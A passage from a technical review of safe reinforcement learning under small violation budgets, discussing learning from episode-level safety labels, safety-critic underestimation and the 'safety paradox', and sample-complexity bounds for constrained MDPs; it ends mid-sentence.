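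If a rough turn always breaks the contents, an intact parcel shows that none of the 16 turns was rough. If the parcel is broken and exactly one turn was at fault, that turn could be any of the 16. If any number of turns may have been at fault, there are 2¹⁶ − 1 = 65,535 possible combinations, and each further turn roughly doubles that number.

If a single turn broke the parcel, the robot could look for it by repeating the trip and taking half of the suspect turns gently. Four such trips are enough, because each one halves the number of suspects, but in the worst case all four break another parcel. Or the robot could repeat only one suspect turn per trip and take the others gently. It would then break at most one more parcel, but might need 15 trips. As in the egg puzzle, the robot can save trials by accepting more violations. Both methods require it to repeat a trip exactly, except for the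 turns it chooses to change, which is seldom possible outside a simulator.

Some violations cannot be traced to a single state or action. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) gives the example of a vehicle whose average speed exceeds a limit. The vehicle may have driven at a permissible speed at many points, so the paper labels whole or partial episodes instead of states.

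Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, study how many more recorded episodes a learner needs when it gets one label per episode instead of one per step. The learner has a fixed set of episodes, each H steps long, and must find a policy within ε of the best one. If the recordings include the reward at each step, the known minimum number of episodes grows as H³/ε². If they include only one noisy total per episode, the number grows as H⁴/ε², and no algorithm can do better in the worst case. For 100-step episodes, the extra factor of H is 100. In the example behind this result, the learner has only two actions and the environment responds without randomness, so the increase comes entirely from merging the step rewards into a total.

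Learning from a yes/no label can be much harder than learning from a numerical total. Ren and Xie also consider tasks in which the label is positive only if every step succeeds. They prove that a learner may need a number of episodes that grows as 2^H, where H is the number of steps. For 20 steps, their formula implies that a learner can need more than 260,000 episodes to bring the expected shortfall below one eighth of the maximum.

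Such a task resembles a combination lock with two options at each of 20 positions. A failed attempt rules out only one of about a million combinations. If every failed attempt is a violation, an agent allowed three violations would use them up almost at once. If the lock showed which positions were right, a single attempt would reveal the whole combination.

These are worst cases. When most episodes are safe, each safe label shows that many steps were safe at once. Chen and colleagues give an algorithm that learns while it explores, and under certain assumptions the number of episodes it needs grows only with the cube of the episode length. But learning can still be hard when episodes are short. Chen and colleagues also construct a two-step problem in which the number of episodes needed grows exponentially with the number of features in the reward function, while with feedback at each step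 it grows only with the square.

### Learning the blame from yes/no answers

*TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026; first released in 2025) trains a neural network to divide the blame for a violation among the steps of an episode. The method assumes that later steps cannot undo a violation, which is true of a crash or of exceeding a limit on total cost. An evaluator looks at a whole episode, or only its first part, and answers whether a violation has occurred yet. If the answer is no at step 20 and yes at step 40, the first violation happened between steps 21 and 40.

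The network reads the episode in order and gives each step t a credit q_t between 0 and 1. The product of the credits so far,

p_t = q₁ × q₂ × … × q_t,

is its estimate of the probability that no violation has occurred by step t. A credit of 1 leaves this probability unchanged, and a low credit marks a step at which it drops sharply. With credits of 1, 0.98, 0.5 and 0.99, for example, the final probability is about 0.49, and the third step gets most of the blame. The network also keeps a running summary of earlier steps, so the same action can get different credits in different circumstances.

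Nobody gives the network the right credits for individual steps. Training compares only their product with the evaluator's answer, through the binary cross-entropy loss

loss = −(1 − c) log p − c log(1 − p),

where c is 1 if a violation has occurred by the labelled step and p is the product up to that step. When c is 0, the loss is smallest if every credit is 1. When c is 1, the product should be close to 0, but the loss does not depend on which credit is low. The network has to work this out by comparing episodes. Steps that are also common in safe episodes need credits near 1, so the blame shifts to steps that appear mainly in unsafe ones.

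To train a policy, Low and colleagues convert each credit into a cost of −log q_t. A credit of 1 gives a cost of 0, and a credit of 0.5 gives a cost of 0.69. The costs in an episode add up to −log p, so a standard CMDP algorithm can use them. The designer chooses what share of episodes should be free of violations, normally 90%. PPO-Lagrangian then trains the policy with a limit of −log 0.9, or about 0.105, on the average total cost per episode.

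This constraint is stricter than the 90% target. Suppose the network gives 95% of episodes a probability of 1 and the other 5% a probability of 0.01. The average probability is about 95%, which meets the target, but the average cost is 0.23, more than twice what the constraint allows. As the policy changes, the evaluator labels new episodes, mainly those where the network's estimates are most uncertain, and the network keeps training on them.

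Low and colleagues tested the method on 12 simulated tasks. In some, a robot had to run fast without breaking a speed limit, and in others it had to stay inside an area or between two boundaries. The simulator assigned a cost of 1 to each unsafe step, and an episode became a violation when its total cost passed 25. The agent never saw these costs or the number 25. They compared the method with a simpler network that estimated both the step costs and the cost limit from yes/no labels. The table shows the number of tasks on which the final policies had an average cost of at most 25.

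| Episodes labelled for TraCeS | Spacing of labels | TraCeS | Simpler network |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 2,600 to 8,800 | every 5 or 20 steps | 12 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 1,000 | every 5 or 20 steps | 12 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| 1,000 | every 100 steps | 2 of 4 | not tested |
| 5,000 | only at the end | 2 of 4 | not tested |

In the first row, the simpler network had labels for 6,000 or 12,000 episodes, more than TraCeS had on most tasks. Even with access to the true costs, PPO-Lagrangian met the limit on only seven of the 12 tasks. Low and colleagues attribute its failures to its known tendency to oscillate around the limit. All these figures are averages over several training runs, so some individual policies may have exceeded the limit.

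The spacing of the labels mattered a great deal. Episodes lasted up to 1,000 steps, so a label every 20 steps gave up to 50 yes/no labels per episode, or 50,000 over 1,000 episodes. With a single label at the end, the policies for a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah had an average cost of 51, twice the limit. Low and colleagues also ran a small test with a human evaluator, who labelled 100 episodes per training run according to whether HalfCheetah fell within 150 steps. The trained policies stayed upright in 67% of test episodes, compared with 50% for an earlier method from *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* and 33% for the simpler network.

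Low and colleagues compared the costs the network assigned to each step with the simulator's hidden costs. The network usually assigned the highest cost near the step at which the true total passed 25. This helps predict the label, but it is a doubtful way to assign fault, because when the limit applies to a total, the 26th unsafe step is no more at fault than any of the 25 before it.

### Learning the blame from recorded stops

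An agent that learns from old recordings cannot get more labels from an evaluator. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings in which a monitor stopped each episode at its first unsafe step. The stop shows when the violation occurred, but not which action caused it. For example, a driver who ends up too close to another car may have made the mistake several seconds earlier.

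One method trains a model to predict from the first t steps whether an episode will end in a violation. Each step's cost is the change in this prediction. Suppose the predictions over four steps are 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9, and the episode does end in a violation. The steps then get costs of 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2, and the last step gets another 0.1 so that the total equals the true label of 1.

This correction makes the costs add up to the original label however poor the predictions are. Every policy therefore keeps the same expected cost, and the best permissible policy stays the same. But the correction does not ensure that the cost is assigned to the steps at fault. A model that always predicts 0, for example, puts the entire cost back on the last step.

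Gelo and colleagues tested the method on highway driving and on a robot arm that had to reach a target without entering a hazardous zone. For each task they recorded 5,000 episodes from policies trained without regard to safety. They compared the method with a policy that ignored safety, one that used the raw stop labels, and one that used a classifier to spot dangerous steps. Redistributing the costs reduced violation rates roughly fivefold, without a statistically significant loss of reward. On the highway, the danger learned from raw labels was concentrated at the point of violation, while the danger learned from redistributed costs rose gradually as the car approached other traffic. When the researchers moved the stop points by up to 15 steps or flipped the labels of 20% of the episodes, the method's violation rate increased less than those of the other two safety-trained policies.

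Gelo and colleagues conclude that stop labels contain enough information to learn safe policies from recordings. Their experiments support this when the recordings contain thousands of episodes from policies that often violated the constraint, which is a very different setting from one with only three violations.

### Learning without blaming single steps

*Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026) avoids estimating step costs because errors in the estimates can accumulate over long tasks. It learns a policy directly from short segments of recorded behaviour, each labelled safe or unsafe. The method makes actions in safe segments more likely and actions in unsafe segments less likely, without identifying which action in a segment was at fault. A harmless action may become less likely because it happened shortly before a dangerous one,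 so the method depends on other, safe segments to restore its probability.

Haroon and Fleming found that even perfect knowledge of the step costs may not be enough to keep a policy within its cost limit. They gave a standard imitation method the exact cost of every step, and it put more weight on recorded actions that looked safer. On two of the running tasks, with a limit of 20, the resulting policies had costs of 235 and 169. Imitating whole episodes chosen for safety kept the cost within the limit on most tasks. The researchers' explanation is that avoiding a hazard takes a sequence of actions, and weighting the steps separately breaks up the sequence. On one navigation task, however, five of 11 versions of the step-by-step method met the limit.

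### What a small budget withholds

All these ways of learning from labels compare safe episodes with unsafe ones, so they need plenty of both. If the delivery robot chooses its routes at random, 1,000 labelled trips contain about five falls. That is already over its budget, and far too few to train a network to recognise what leads to a fall. Choosing the most informative trips to label saves the evaluator's time, but it does not prevent any falls, because the robot has already made the trips. (Safety critics, which learn to predict future violations, face the same shortage.)

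Low and colleagues acknowledge that their method, like other Lagrangian methods, can cause violations during training. They suggest collecting labels from past failures or simulation. Violations from these sources would not count towards the limit for a new learning run, but they would have to resemble the ones the agent could cause in that run.

More labels may not show which action is at fault either. Suppose the robot always speeds up just before it turns, and half of these manoeuvres end in a fall. Credits of 0.5 for speeding up and 1 for turning multiply to 0.5, which fits the labels exactly. So do credits of 1 and 0.5, or about 0.71 for each. To tell these explanations apart, the robot has to speed up without turning or turn without speeding up, and either could end in another fall.

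Low and colleagues therefore describe their credits as substitutes for the hidden costs that are useful for control but need not match them. The simpler network in their comparison has a similar ambiguity, because adding the same amount to its estimates of an episode's total cost and of the limit leaves the predicted label unchanged. Haroon and Fleming measured how much this kind of ambiguity matters in models that learn from comparisons of clips. Separately trained models ranked whole episodes consistently, but their top-ranked 1% of steps overlapped by 39% to 92%, depending on the task and the training run.

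An agent that acts on the wrong explanation can become less safe. Gelo and colleagues note that their method finds statistical associations, not causes. If drivers brake hard just before most collisions, a model may assign a high cost to braking, and a policy that avoids braking will collide more often. Further exploration may not correct this error. Chen and colleagues show that a learner that fits step rewards to episode outcomes, and then uses them to plan its exploration, can get stuck where it gathers no informative data and, in the worst case, never collects the episodes that would reveal its mistake.

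## Why risk estimates can get worse as the agent gets safer

An agent with a small violation budget has to recognise danger before any harm occurs. Many algorithms do this with a safety critic, a neural network that predicts the violations that will follow an action in a given state. The critic learns about danger from the agent's violations, so it has fewer examples to learn from as the agent gets safer.

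### How a safety critic learns

A critic could learn by waiting until each episode ends and comparing its predictions with what happened. Most algorithms use bootstrapping instead, which corrects the prediction for one state using the prediction for the next. Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*, compute a target for each recorded step:

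target = c + (1 − c) × γ × F(s′).

Here c is the violation indicator for the current state, F(s′) is the critic's own prediction for the next state, and γ is a discount factor just below 1. The target is 1 if the current state is a violation, and otherwise slightly less than the prediction for the next state.

Suppose the delivery robot walks down a ramp and falls at the bottom, while all the critic's predictions are still close to zero. The fall gives the last state a target of 1. Every earlier state on the ramp gets a target of about zero, because the prediction for the state after it is still about zero. Once the critic has learned to predict 1 at the bottom, the state just before it gets a target of 0.99 (if γ = 0.99), and further updates raise the predictions up the ramp one state at a time. The barrier learner's marks also spread backwards, but they are permanent. A neural network's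 predictions move only a little towards each target, and later updates for similar-looking states can undo the change.

When violations are rare, nearly all the targets are close to zero. If the robot chooses its 20 routes at random and each trip takes 100 steps, one step in 20,000 ends in a fall. Yang and colleagues train their critic on batches of 256 recorded steps. About one such batch in 80 would contain a fall, and in the rest every target would come from the critic's own predictions. If the robot then learns to avoid the dangerous routes and takes them on only 1% of its trips, one new step in 500,000 ends in a fall.

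A dangerous state gets a target of zero, which would be correct for a safe state, as long as no recorded violation has followed it. In Gelo and colleagues' highway experiment, the critic trained on raw stop labels missed such states close to other vehicles.

A critic can also forget what it learned from earlier kinds of failure. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, describe this problem for a simulated four-legged robot. As the policy improves, falls become rare in the data, and the critic may overfit to the current stage of training. They therefore store unsafe samples separately and draw a fixed share of every batch from them. They also label a state unsafe if the robot falls soon afterwards. The best window was 25 steps, or half a second, which gives about 25 unsafe examples per fall.

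With these and other changes, the robot withstood pushes and uneven ground better than it did with two comparison methods. Those comparisons test the whole system, so they do not show how much the separate store contributes. Replaying old falls does not reveal new failures, and it distorts the critic's risk estimates. If one sample in 1,000 is unsafe but unsafe samples fill half of each batch, the critic will estimate a risk of 50% for a state whose true risk is 0.1%.

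### The safety paradox

Yang and colleagues argue that risk estimates get worse systematically, and they call this the safety paradox. A safer policy produces fewer violations, so the estimate of danger becomes less accurate, and the policy then becomes less safe. Rare rewards do not cause the same cycle, because an agent that finds one learns to return to it and so collects more data about it.

Their critic estimates a feasibility function, which marks the states from which a policy will never violate the constraint. The one they use is the constraint decay function,

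F(s) = E[γ^N],

where N is the number of steps until the first violation when the agent starts in state s and follows the policy. With γ = 0.99, a state that always leads to a violation after 10 steps has a value of 0.90, and one that always leads to a violation after 100 steps has a value of 0.37. If the policy never violates the constraint from a state, N is infinite and the value is 0.

To simplify the mathematics, Yang and colleagues first set bootstrapping aside. They imagine running the policy K times from the same state and averaging γ^N over the K runs. They prove that the expected relative error of this average is at most

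|ln γ| × σ/√K + (ln γ)² × σ²/γ^μ,

where μ is the mean of N and σ² is its variance. The bound rises with σ, so the estimate may be worse when the time of the first violation is hard to predict.

They then prove that, under certain conditions, the variance of N is at least as large for a safer policy. They measure how far each state is from a violation, for example by the distance to the nearest obstacle, and call a policy safer if its next step is less likely to reduce that distance. A safer policy therefore moves the agent more often to states far from an obstacle. From there, the agent has to pass through more stages before it hits the obstacle, and each stage adds uncertainty.

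A random walk shows how large the effect can be. Suppose an obstacle is L steps away. At every step the agent moves closer with probability q, which is more than one half, and otherwise moves one step away. The mean and variance of N are then

μ = L/(2q − 1) and σ² = 4q(1 − q)L/(2q − 1)³.

With the obstacle 10 steps away, an agent with q = 0.9 hits it after 12.5 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 2.7. For a safer agent with q = 0.6, the average is 50 steps and the standard deviation is 35. (The paper's appendix has L² instead of L in the variance. That would be right if all L stages took the same time, but their durations are independent.)

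Yang and colleagues argue less formally that the result extends to bootstrapping, because the larger variance carries over into the targets. They make a similar argument for critics that predict the discounted number of violations, as in a CMDP.

### An example with constant risk

The effect is easiest to calculate when every step has the same risk p of a violation. The variance of γ^N divided by the square of its mean is then

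(1 − γ(1 − p))² / (p(1 − γ²(1 − p))) − 1,

and the square root of this is the relative spread of an estimate from a single run. The table gives the results for γ = 0.99. The last column shows how many runs the agent has to average to bring the standard error down to 10% of the true value.

| Risk per step | Average steps to first violation | True value of F | Relative spread of one run | Runs for 10% accuracy |
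|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 33 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.09 | 2.2 | 480 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 7.1 | 5,000 |

When the policy becomes 100 times safer, from a risk of 0.1 to 0.001, the agent needs about 480 times as many runs. Each run that continues to its first violation uses up one permitted violation, so at a risk of 0.001 the agent commits about 480 violations to make the estimate. The agent could stop each run after 460 steps, when γ^N has fallen below 0.01 and a later violation would hardly change the average. But it would still commit about 180 violations to estimate the danger of a single state.

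A neural network can generalise from similar states instead of learning the risk of each state from scratch. This reduces the number of violations needed for training, but only if those states are similarly dangerous.

### How far the argument reaches

The theorems concern an upper bound on the error, and a rising upper bound does not prove that the error itself rises. The bound can also be extremely loose. For one run at a risk of 0.001, the bound on the relative error is about 2.3 million, while the actual spread is 2.2. Nearly all of the bound comes from a part that does not depend on K, the number of runs averaged, so it stays at about 2.3 million even as averaging more runs shrinks the actual error towards zero.

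In the constant-risk example, the relative error rises as the policy gets safer, but the absolute error rises and then falls. The standard deviation of a single run is 0.08 at a risk of 0.1, peaks at about 0.3 at a risk of around 0.006, and drops to 0.07 at a risk of 0.0001. The estimate for a very safe policy is therefore inaccurate relative to the tiny true value, but still close to zero.

The kind of error that matters depends on how the agent uses the estimate. Yang and colleagues' algorithm treats an action as safe if its estimated value is at most 0.1. With γ = 0.99, a constant risk of about 0.0011 per step gives that value. An agent whose risk is ten times lower can have a large relative error and still classify its actions correctly. At a risk of 0.001, the true value of 0.09 is just under the threshold, and estimates from single runs have a standard deviation of 0.2. Most misclassifications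 will occur near the threshold.

The theorems also cover only states from which a violation eventually happens. If the policy never violates the constraint from a state, every run correctly returns 0. The variance result also requires both policies to be at least as likely to move towards danger as away from it. Many policies that people would call safe do not meet this condition. In the random walk, an agent with q = 0.4 moves away from the obstacle more often than towards it, and has only a 1.7% chance of ever hitting an obstacle 10 steps away. The theorem does not apply to this agent, but its risk is still hard to estimate, because about 57 out of 58 runs would contain no violation.

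The rule of three also shows that rare events take many trials to measure, so the practical difficulty does not depend on the theorems. Experiments are needed to determine whether this difficulty makes a learning agent less safe.

### Looking for violations on purpose

Yang and colleagues tested their explanation on 14 simulated tasks from the Safety-Gymnasium benchmark. In eight, a robot had to navigate safely, and in six it had to run without exceeding a speed limit. They compared a standard version of their algorithm with one that collects extra violations. By the end of training with the standard version, violations made up less than 1% of the replay buffer, the store of past experience, in nearly all tasks. The buffer could hold all two million steps of a training run, so it still contained the early violations, but later safe steps had diluted them.

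The other version, feasible dual policy iteration, trains a second policy to violate the constraint. Whenever the critic rates more than 95% of recent states as safe, this policy collects half of the new samples, while the total number of samples stays the same. In most tasks, the share of violations in the buffer was about ten times higher than with the standard version.

A critic trained on unweighted data from a reckless policy would misestimate the risk of a careful one. The algorithm therefore weights each sample by how likely the main policy was to produce it, relative to the second policy. If the main policy would take an action with probability 0.2 and the second policy with probability 0.6, the weight for that step is one third. Weights multiply along an episode, so after ten such steps the sample's weight is only 1/59,049 and it has almost no influence. To prevent this, the algorithm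 limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies. In the recorded paths, the second policy headed for roughly the same goal as the main one but went through the hazards.

The extra violations improved the critic. Yang and colleagues measured its errors on 100,000 states after training and report them for four tasks. In those tasks, the errors clustered more tightly around zero with the second policy than without it. Averaged over all 14 tasks, the main policy also violated the constraints least of nine algorithms and earned almost the highest reward. In a task where a simple robot must reach a goal among hazards, the second policy reduced the main policy's average from 0.61 violating steps per episode to 0.09. In a pushing task the average fell from 0.78 to 0.44, but results varied so much between the five training runs that this difference may be due to chance.

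These results support the claim that more violations make the critic more accurate. They are weaker evidence for the cycle itself, because they compare two algorithms at the end of training and do not track one critic's error as its policy becomes safer. Yang and colleagues also write that the paradox inherently prevents policies from reaching zero violations, but the standard version of their algorithm and two of the comparison methods averaged 0.00 violating steps per episode on one of the running tasks.

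More violations are not always better either. In a test on eight tasks, the researchers activated the second policy once 50% of recent states looked safe, instead of 90%. The main policy's average cost rose from 0.1% to 2% of the cost of PPO, which ignores safety. They suggest the data may have become too different from what the main policy would produce.

The method is unsuitable for an agent with a small violation budget because it works by causing more violations. If 1% of the steps in a two-million-step run are violations, that is 20,000 steps, and the second policy raises the share about tenfold. Yang and colleagues intend the method for training in a simulator.

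### Why estimates are often too low

When violations are rare, most of the critic's errors are too low, which does more harm than if they were equally likely to be too high or too low. In the constant-risk example, a single run underestimates F in 39% of cases at a risk of 0.1 and in 79% at a risk of 0.001. The average over many runs is still correct because an occasional early violation produces an estimate that is far too high, but an agent with few runs will probably not have seen an early violation.

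The way algorithms choose actions adds another bias. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, explain that an algorithm over its cost limit looks for the actions with the lowest estimated cost. Every estimate contains some error, and the lowest one is probably too low. Suppose five actions all have a true expected cost of 10, and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2. The lowest estimate will be about 7.7 on average. If the cost limit is 8, the agent will often find an action that looks permissible although none is. Bootstrapping then passes the low estimate on to earlier states.

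Gao and colleagues measured this bias in two established algorithms, CPO and PID Lagrangian. They compared the critics' predictions with the average cost over 1,000 episodes and found that the predictions were consistently too low in several simulated environments. An unsafe action with a high reward can then look safe, and the agent keeps choosing it.

Their own method, MICE, keeps a memory of unsafe states and adds an extra cost to any state that resembles them. It compares the current state with the ten most similar states in memory. Each of these adds an amount

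K = ξ/(l² + ξ),

where l is the distance between the two states in a compressed description and ξ is 0.001. An identical state adds 1, while a state at a distance of 0.1 adds only 0.09. The extra cost is the square root of the sum, which the method then rescales. MICE also compares the critic's predictions with recent episodes, and reduces the extra cost when the predictions become too high.

In tests on four navigation tasks and four running tasks, MICE exceeded the cost limit less than the comparison methods did and earned similar or higher rewards. Its predictions also came close to the true costs. The researchers then replaced the extra cost with a fixed amount that was the same in every state. The agent earned less, and it exceeded the limit more often with a fixed amount of 5 than with 3. So the benefit seems to come from raising the estimates near known dangers and not from general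 caution. (Some other methods make the critic deliberately overestimate risk.)

The cost limit in most of these tests was 25 per episode, and training lasted about 10,000 episodes, so an agent could commit nearly 250,000 violations and still meet the limit.

MICE can also detect only dangers similar to those already encountered. Its memory is filled with unsafe states from the latest version of the policy so that it matches the agent's current behavior, but a policy that rarely violates the constraint produces few such states. Ju and colleagues instead keep old failures long term, which preserves rare examples but may include some that the current policy could no longer reach. Gao and colleagues suggest filling the memory from existing recordings where unsafe states are too expensive to collect, as in driving.

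### Poor exploration or poor estimates?

An agent may commit too many violations during training because its exploration rule is too risky or because its critic underestimates the danger. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) tests an algorithm, COX-Q, that addresses both problems. Its exploration rule steers the agent towards promising actions but takes a smaller step, or none, if the predicted cost would exceed the limit. Its critics predict the whole range of possible future costs, not only the average, which can hide rare high costs.

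To separate the effects of the critics and the new exploration rule, Li and colleagues ran the algorithm with the critics alone, with the critics and an older exploration rule, and in full. On running tasks with a speed limit, the older rule drove up the cost during training, while the new one kept it within the cost limit. On navigation tasks, where the robot meets obstacles only occasionally, all three versions performed about equally well. The critics underestimated the cost early in training on these tasks, and the agent exceeded its cost limit in the same period. They conclude that when costs are sparse, the main bottleneck is underestimation rather than the exploration rule.

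The versions were similar partly because the new rule behaves differently from the older one mainly when an action with higher expected reward also has higher expected cost. On the navigation tasks, this happened in fewer than 10% of the first 200,000 steps, and on one task in fewer than 2%. The experiment therefore shows that the choice of rule mattered little on those tasks, but the only evidence that underestimation caused the violations is that the two occurred at the same time. A version with access to the true expected costs would have tested this more directly.

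There is still good reason to expect poor estimates to undermine careful exploration, because the rule takes a smaller step only if the critic predicts too high a cost. If the critic predicts almost no cost for a dangerous step, the agent takes that step in full. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their rule assumes accurate cost estimates and does not control the cost effectively without them, especially early in training.

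### A danger missing from the model

For agents that have to learn in the real world, Yang and colleagues point to methods that permit violations only inside a model of the environment. These methods have the agent practise in the model and use its real experience to improve the model. But if the model was learned from data with no examples of a danger, practising in it can teach the agent to do exactly the wrong thing.

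*Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (Shmueli and Shperberg, 2026) proves this with a two-action problem. The safe action has a reward and cost of 0, the unsafe action has a reward and cost of 1, and the cost limit is 0. The model predicts both rewards correctly, but it predicts a cost of 0 for both actions because its data never included the unsafe event.

The agent chooses the action with the highest value of

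reward − β × predicted cost,

where β is the price of a violation, which the algorithm adjusts as in the Lagrangian methods. The safe action is worth 0 − β × 0 = 0, and the unsafe action is worth 1 − β × 0 = 1. The agent therefore takes the unsafe action. The real violation raises β, but this changes neither value, so the agent takes the unsafe action again. The price rises without limit while the agent's behaviour stays the same.

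A slightly better model would work, but slowly. If it predicted a cost of 0.01 for the unsafe action, the agent would stop choosing that action once β exceeded 100. If each violation raised β by 0.1, this would take 1,000 violations.

The example assumes that the model never learns from the agent's violations. Real algorithms keep training their models on new data, so the model should eventually predict the danger. But a single violation among many thousands of safe steps may barely change the model's prediction, and the agent may keep violating the constraint in the meantime. An agent permitted three violations could commit all three before its model improves enough.

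Missing one danger completely is also worse than underestimating every danger by the same proportion. If a model predicts two thirds of the true risk everywhere, the algorithm can correct this by raising the penalty weight by half, but raising the weight has no effect where the model predicts zero risk.

Shmueli and Shperberg also compared predicted and actual costs in 18 training runs of their own algorithm, in which several agents learn partly from episodes that a learned model generates. The model's predictions were too low in 17 of the runs, by about a third in both a simulated battle and a running task. In the battle task, the model was nearly always right about the cost of a given situation. Its errors seem to have come from predicting what would happen next, which can lead a model to underestimate how often its agent will have accidents.

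### The curse of rarity in driving

Developers of self-driving cars face the same shortage of dangerous examples on a much larger scale. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, argue that safety-critical events are so rare, and traffic situations so varied, that most driving data contain very little information about danger. They also describe how a safer car encounters fewer critical events, which makes it harder to improve the car further, a problem that Yang and colleagues later called a paradox.

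They write that in data for systems that recognise objects on the road, ordinary examples often outnumber safety-critical ones by more than a million to one. The usual ways of rebalancing data typically handle ratios of up to about a thousand to one. Because safety-critical events are so rare, testing a finished car could also take hundreds of millions of miles of driving.

Liu and Feng also compare two estimates of the gradient, the direction in which training adjusts a neural network. One uses all the data, and the other uses only the critical situations. They prove that if one situation in a million is critical, the estimate from all the data has at least a million times the variance of the other. The proof assumes that normal driving contributes nothing to the gradient on average, and that the typical size of a contribution is the same for normal and critical situations.

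This result compares two estimates, so it does not show that the estimate from all the data becomes noisier as critical events become rarer. But under the same assumptions, the useful part of the gradient comes only from critical events and shrinks as they become rarer. The random contributions from normal driving do not shrink, so they eventually obscure it. Discarding normal data removes this noise but does not add critical events. It also requires someone to define in advance which situations are critical, a task Liu and Feng consider difficult.

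They propose three approaches, which developers can combine. The first is to collect or generate more critical events and train on them more efficiently. The second is to build systems that generalise better, as people do when they learn to drive in less than about a hundred hours. The third is to prevent critical events, for example with defensive driving rules or roadside sensors. Prevention protects people immediately, but it leaves the car with fewer critical events to learn from.

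## What a tight limit does to policy updates

After each batch of episodes, a typical algorithm for constrained problems compares the measured cost with the limit d and changes the policy slightly. With a lower limit, the algorithm has to measure a smaller cost more precisely, and it can change the policy less each time without exceeding the limit.

### Strict and relaxed feasibility

Theorists count how many samples an agent needs to find a policy whose expected reward is within ε of the best permissible policy's. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022) distinguishes two versions of this problem. Relaxed feasibility allows the policy that the algorithm returns to exceed the cost limit by up to ε, while strict feasibility doesn't allow it to exceed the limit at all.

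In their model the agent has a simulator. It can name any state and action, and the simulator returns a random next state. The algorithm may fail with a small probability, on the order of δ. Leaving out constants and minor logarithmic factors, relaxed feasibility takes at most

SA log(1/δ) / ((1 − γ)³ε²)

samples, and strict feasibility takes at most

SA log(1/δ) / ((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²).

S and A are the numbers of states and actions, γ is the discount factor, and 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of future steps that matter. ζ is the Slater constant:

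ζ = d − (the lowest expected cost of any policy).

Under relaxed feasibility, the agent needs no more samples than it would without a constraint, apart from constant and logarithmic factors. Strict feasibility multiplies that number of samples by 1/((1 − γ)²ζ²), which is 10,000 if γ = 0.99 and ζ = 1.

Vaswani and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do substantially better under strict feasibility. They construct SA + 1 problems that differ only in how one action in one state affects what happens next. To tell which one it faces, an algorithm has to test every action in every state. This lower bound is for the worst case, when γ is close to 1 and both ε and δ are small enough, so an algorithm may need far fewer samples on an easier problem.

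Relaxed feasibility is less helpful when the limit is low. If d is 0.05, a policy that may exceed it by 1 is hardly constrained. Keeping the excess below 0.05 requires ε = 0.05, which takes 400 times as many samples as ε = 1.

### Why a narrow gap is expensive

A version of Vaswani and colleagues' two-option example shows where the factor 1/ζ² comes from. Suppose the delivery robot has a fast route that earns 1 per trip and carries a 2d risk of a fall. It also has a slow route that earns nothing and carries no risk, so ζ equals d. The best permissible policy takes each route half the time.

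Suppose the robot has overestimated the risk on the slow route by 0.001. To be sure of meeting the limit, it has to take the fast route less often. If d is 0.05, it takes the fast route on 49.5% of trips instead of 50%. If d is 0.005, the same error reduces the share to 44.4%, and the robot loses about eleven times as much reward.

The agent must therefore estimate costs to within about ε(1 − γ)ζ to keep the loss of reward below ε. Replacing ε with this smaller error in the relaxed-feasibility formula gives the strict-feasibility formula.

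A violation indicator is never negative, so no policy can have an expected cost below zero, and ζ can be at most d. If some policy never violates the constraint, lowering d from 25 to 1 lowers ζ from 25 to 1 and raises the bound 625-fold. If the safest policy instead has an expected cost of 0.9, ζ falls from 24.1 to 0.1, and the bound rises about 58,000-fold.

At d = 0, ζ is zero, so the bound would involve dividing by zero and no longer applies. Learning can still be possible, because the agent can rule out an action after a single violation instead of estimating an average. A limit just above zero can therefore require more samples than a limit of exactly zero.

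Multiple constraints may make the problem harder. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos, 2025) gives an algorithm for m constraints whose sample complexity bound grows with m under relaxed feasibility and with m³ under strict feasibility. The m³ growth is probably avoidable, since the paper cites an earlier algorithm whose bound grows only with m, although that bound depends more heavily on 1/(1 − γ).

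### Samples are not violations

These bounds count samples from a simulator. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, released in February 2026, extends them to an agent that learns by acting in its environment. With episodes of H steps, the agent needs about

SAH³/ε² episodes under relaxed feasibility, and SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) under strict feasibility.

The second formula matches Vaswani and colleagues' lower bound, with H in place of 1/(1 − γ). Learning online therefore takes about as many samples as learning from a simulator.

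The "zero violation" policy that the algorithm returns is a mixture of all the policies the agent used while learning. Before each episode, the agent picks one of them at random and follows it. The mixture must average at most d violations per episode, so policies below this limit can offset policies above it. With d = 0.05, 5% of the policies in the mixture can commit one violation in every episode if the other 95% commit none.

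The total number of violations during learning can increase when the limit gets tighter. For a problem with 20 states, four actions, ten steps per episode and ε = 1, in which the safest policy never violates the constraint, the formula gives 8 million episodes for d = 1, ignoring constants and logarithms. An agent that stays at the limit throughout commits about 8 million violations. For d = 0.1, the formula gives 800 million episodes and 80 million violations. The limit is ten times lower, but the agent needs 100 times as many episodes to learn, so the total rises tenfold. A particular problem may be much easier than this worst case, but the bounds do not guarantee that an agent will stay within a total budget of three violations.

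### How one violation changes the price

Practical algorithms usually have no simulator of this kind and no known value of ζ. Lagrangian methods adjust the price of a violation, λ, after each batch of episodes. The agent calculates the average number of violations per episode, Ĉ, and updates the price:

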